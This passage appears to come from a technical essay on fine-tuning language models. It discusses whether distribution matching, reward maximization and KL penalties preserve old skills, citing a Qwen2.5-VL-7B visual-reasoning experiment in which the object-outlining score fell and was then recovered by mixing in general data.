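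Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing distribution matching on unrelated skills. It shows that matching a target on old prompts can preserve an old skill while reward maximization teaches a new one. The experiment didn't test whether a model that learned conversation by DPG, with no access to the old prompts, would have kept its mathematical ability.

Training without a KL penalty can also improve most skills and damage one. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as well as text, on visual reasoning problems alone. Seven of nine benchmark scores rose, including several for reasoning, but the score for outlining objects in images fell from 65.1 to 57.6. Mixing general data back into training kept it at 65.2. Adding a KL penalty to the same mixture left the outlining score at 65.1 and lowered the score on a hard reasoning benchmark from 31.9 to 29.6.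 The penalty therefore no longer helped preserve the old skill once the training data covered it.
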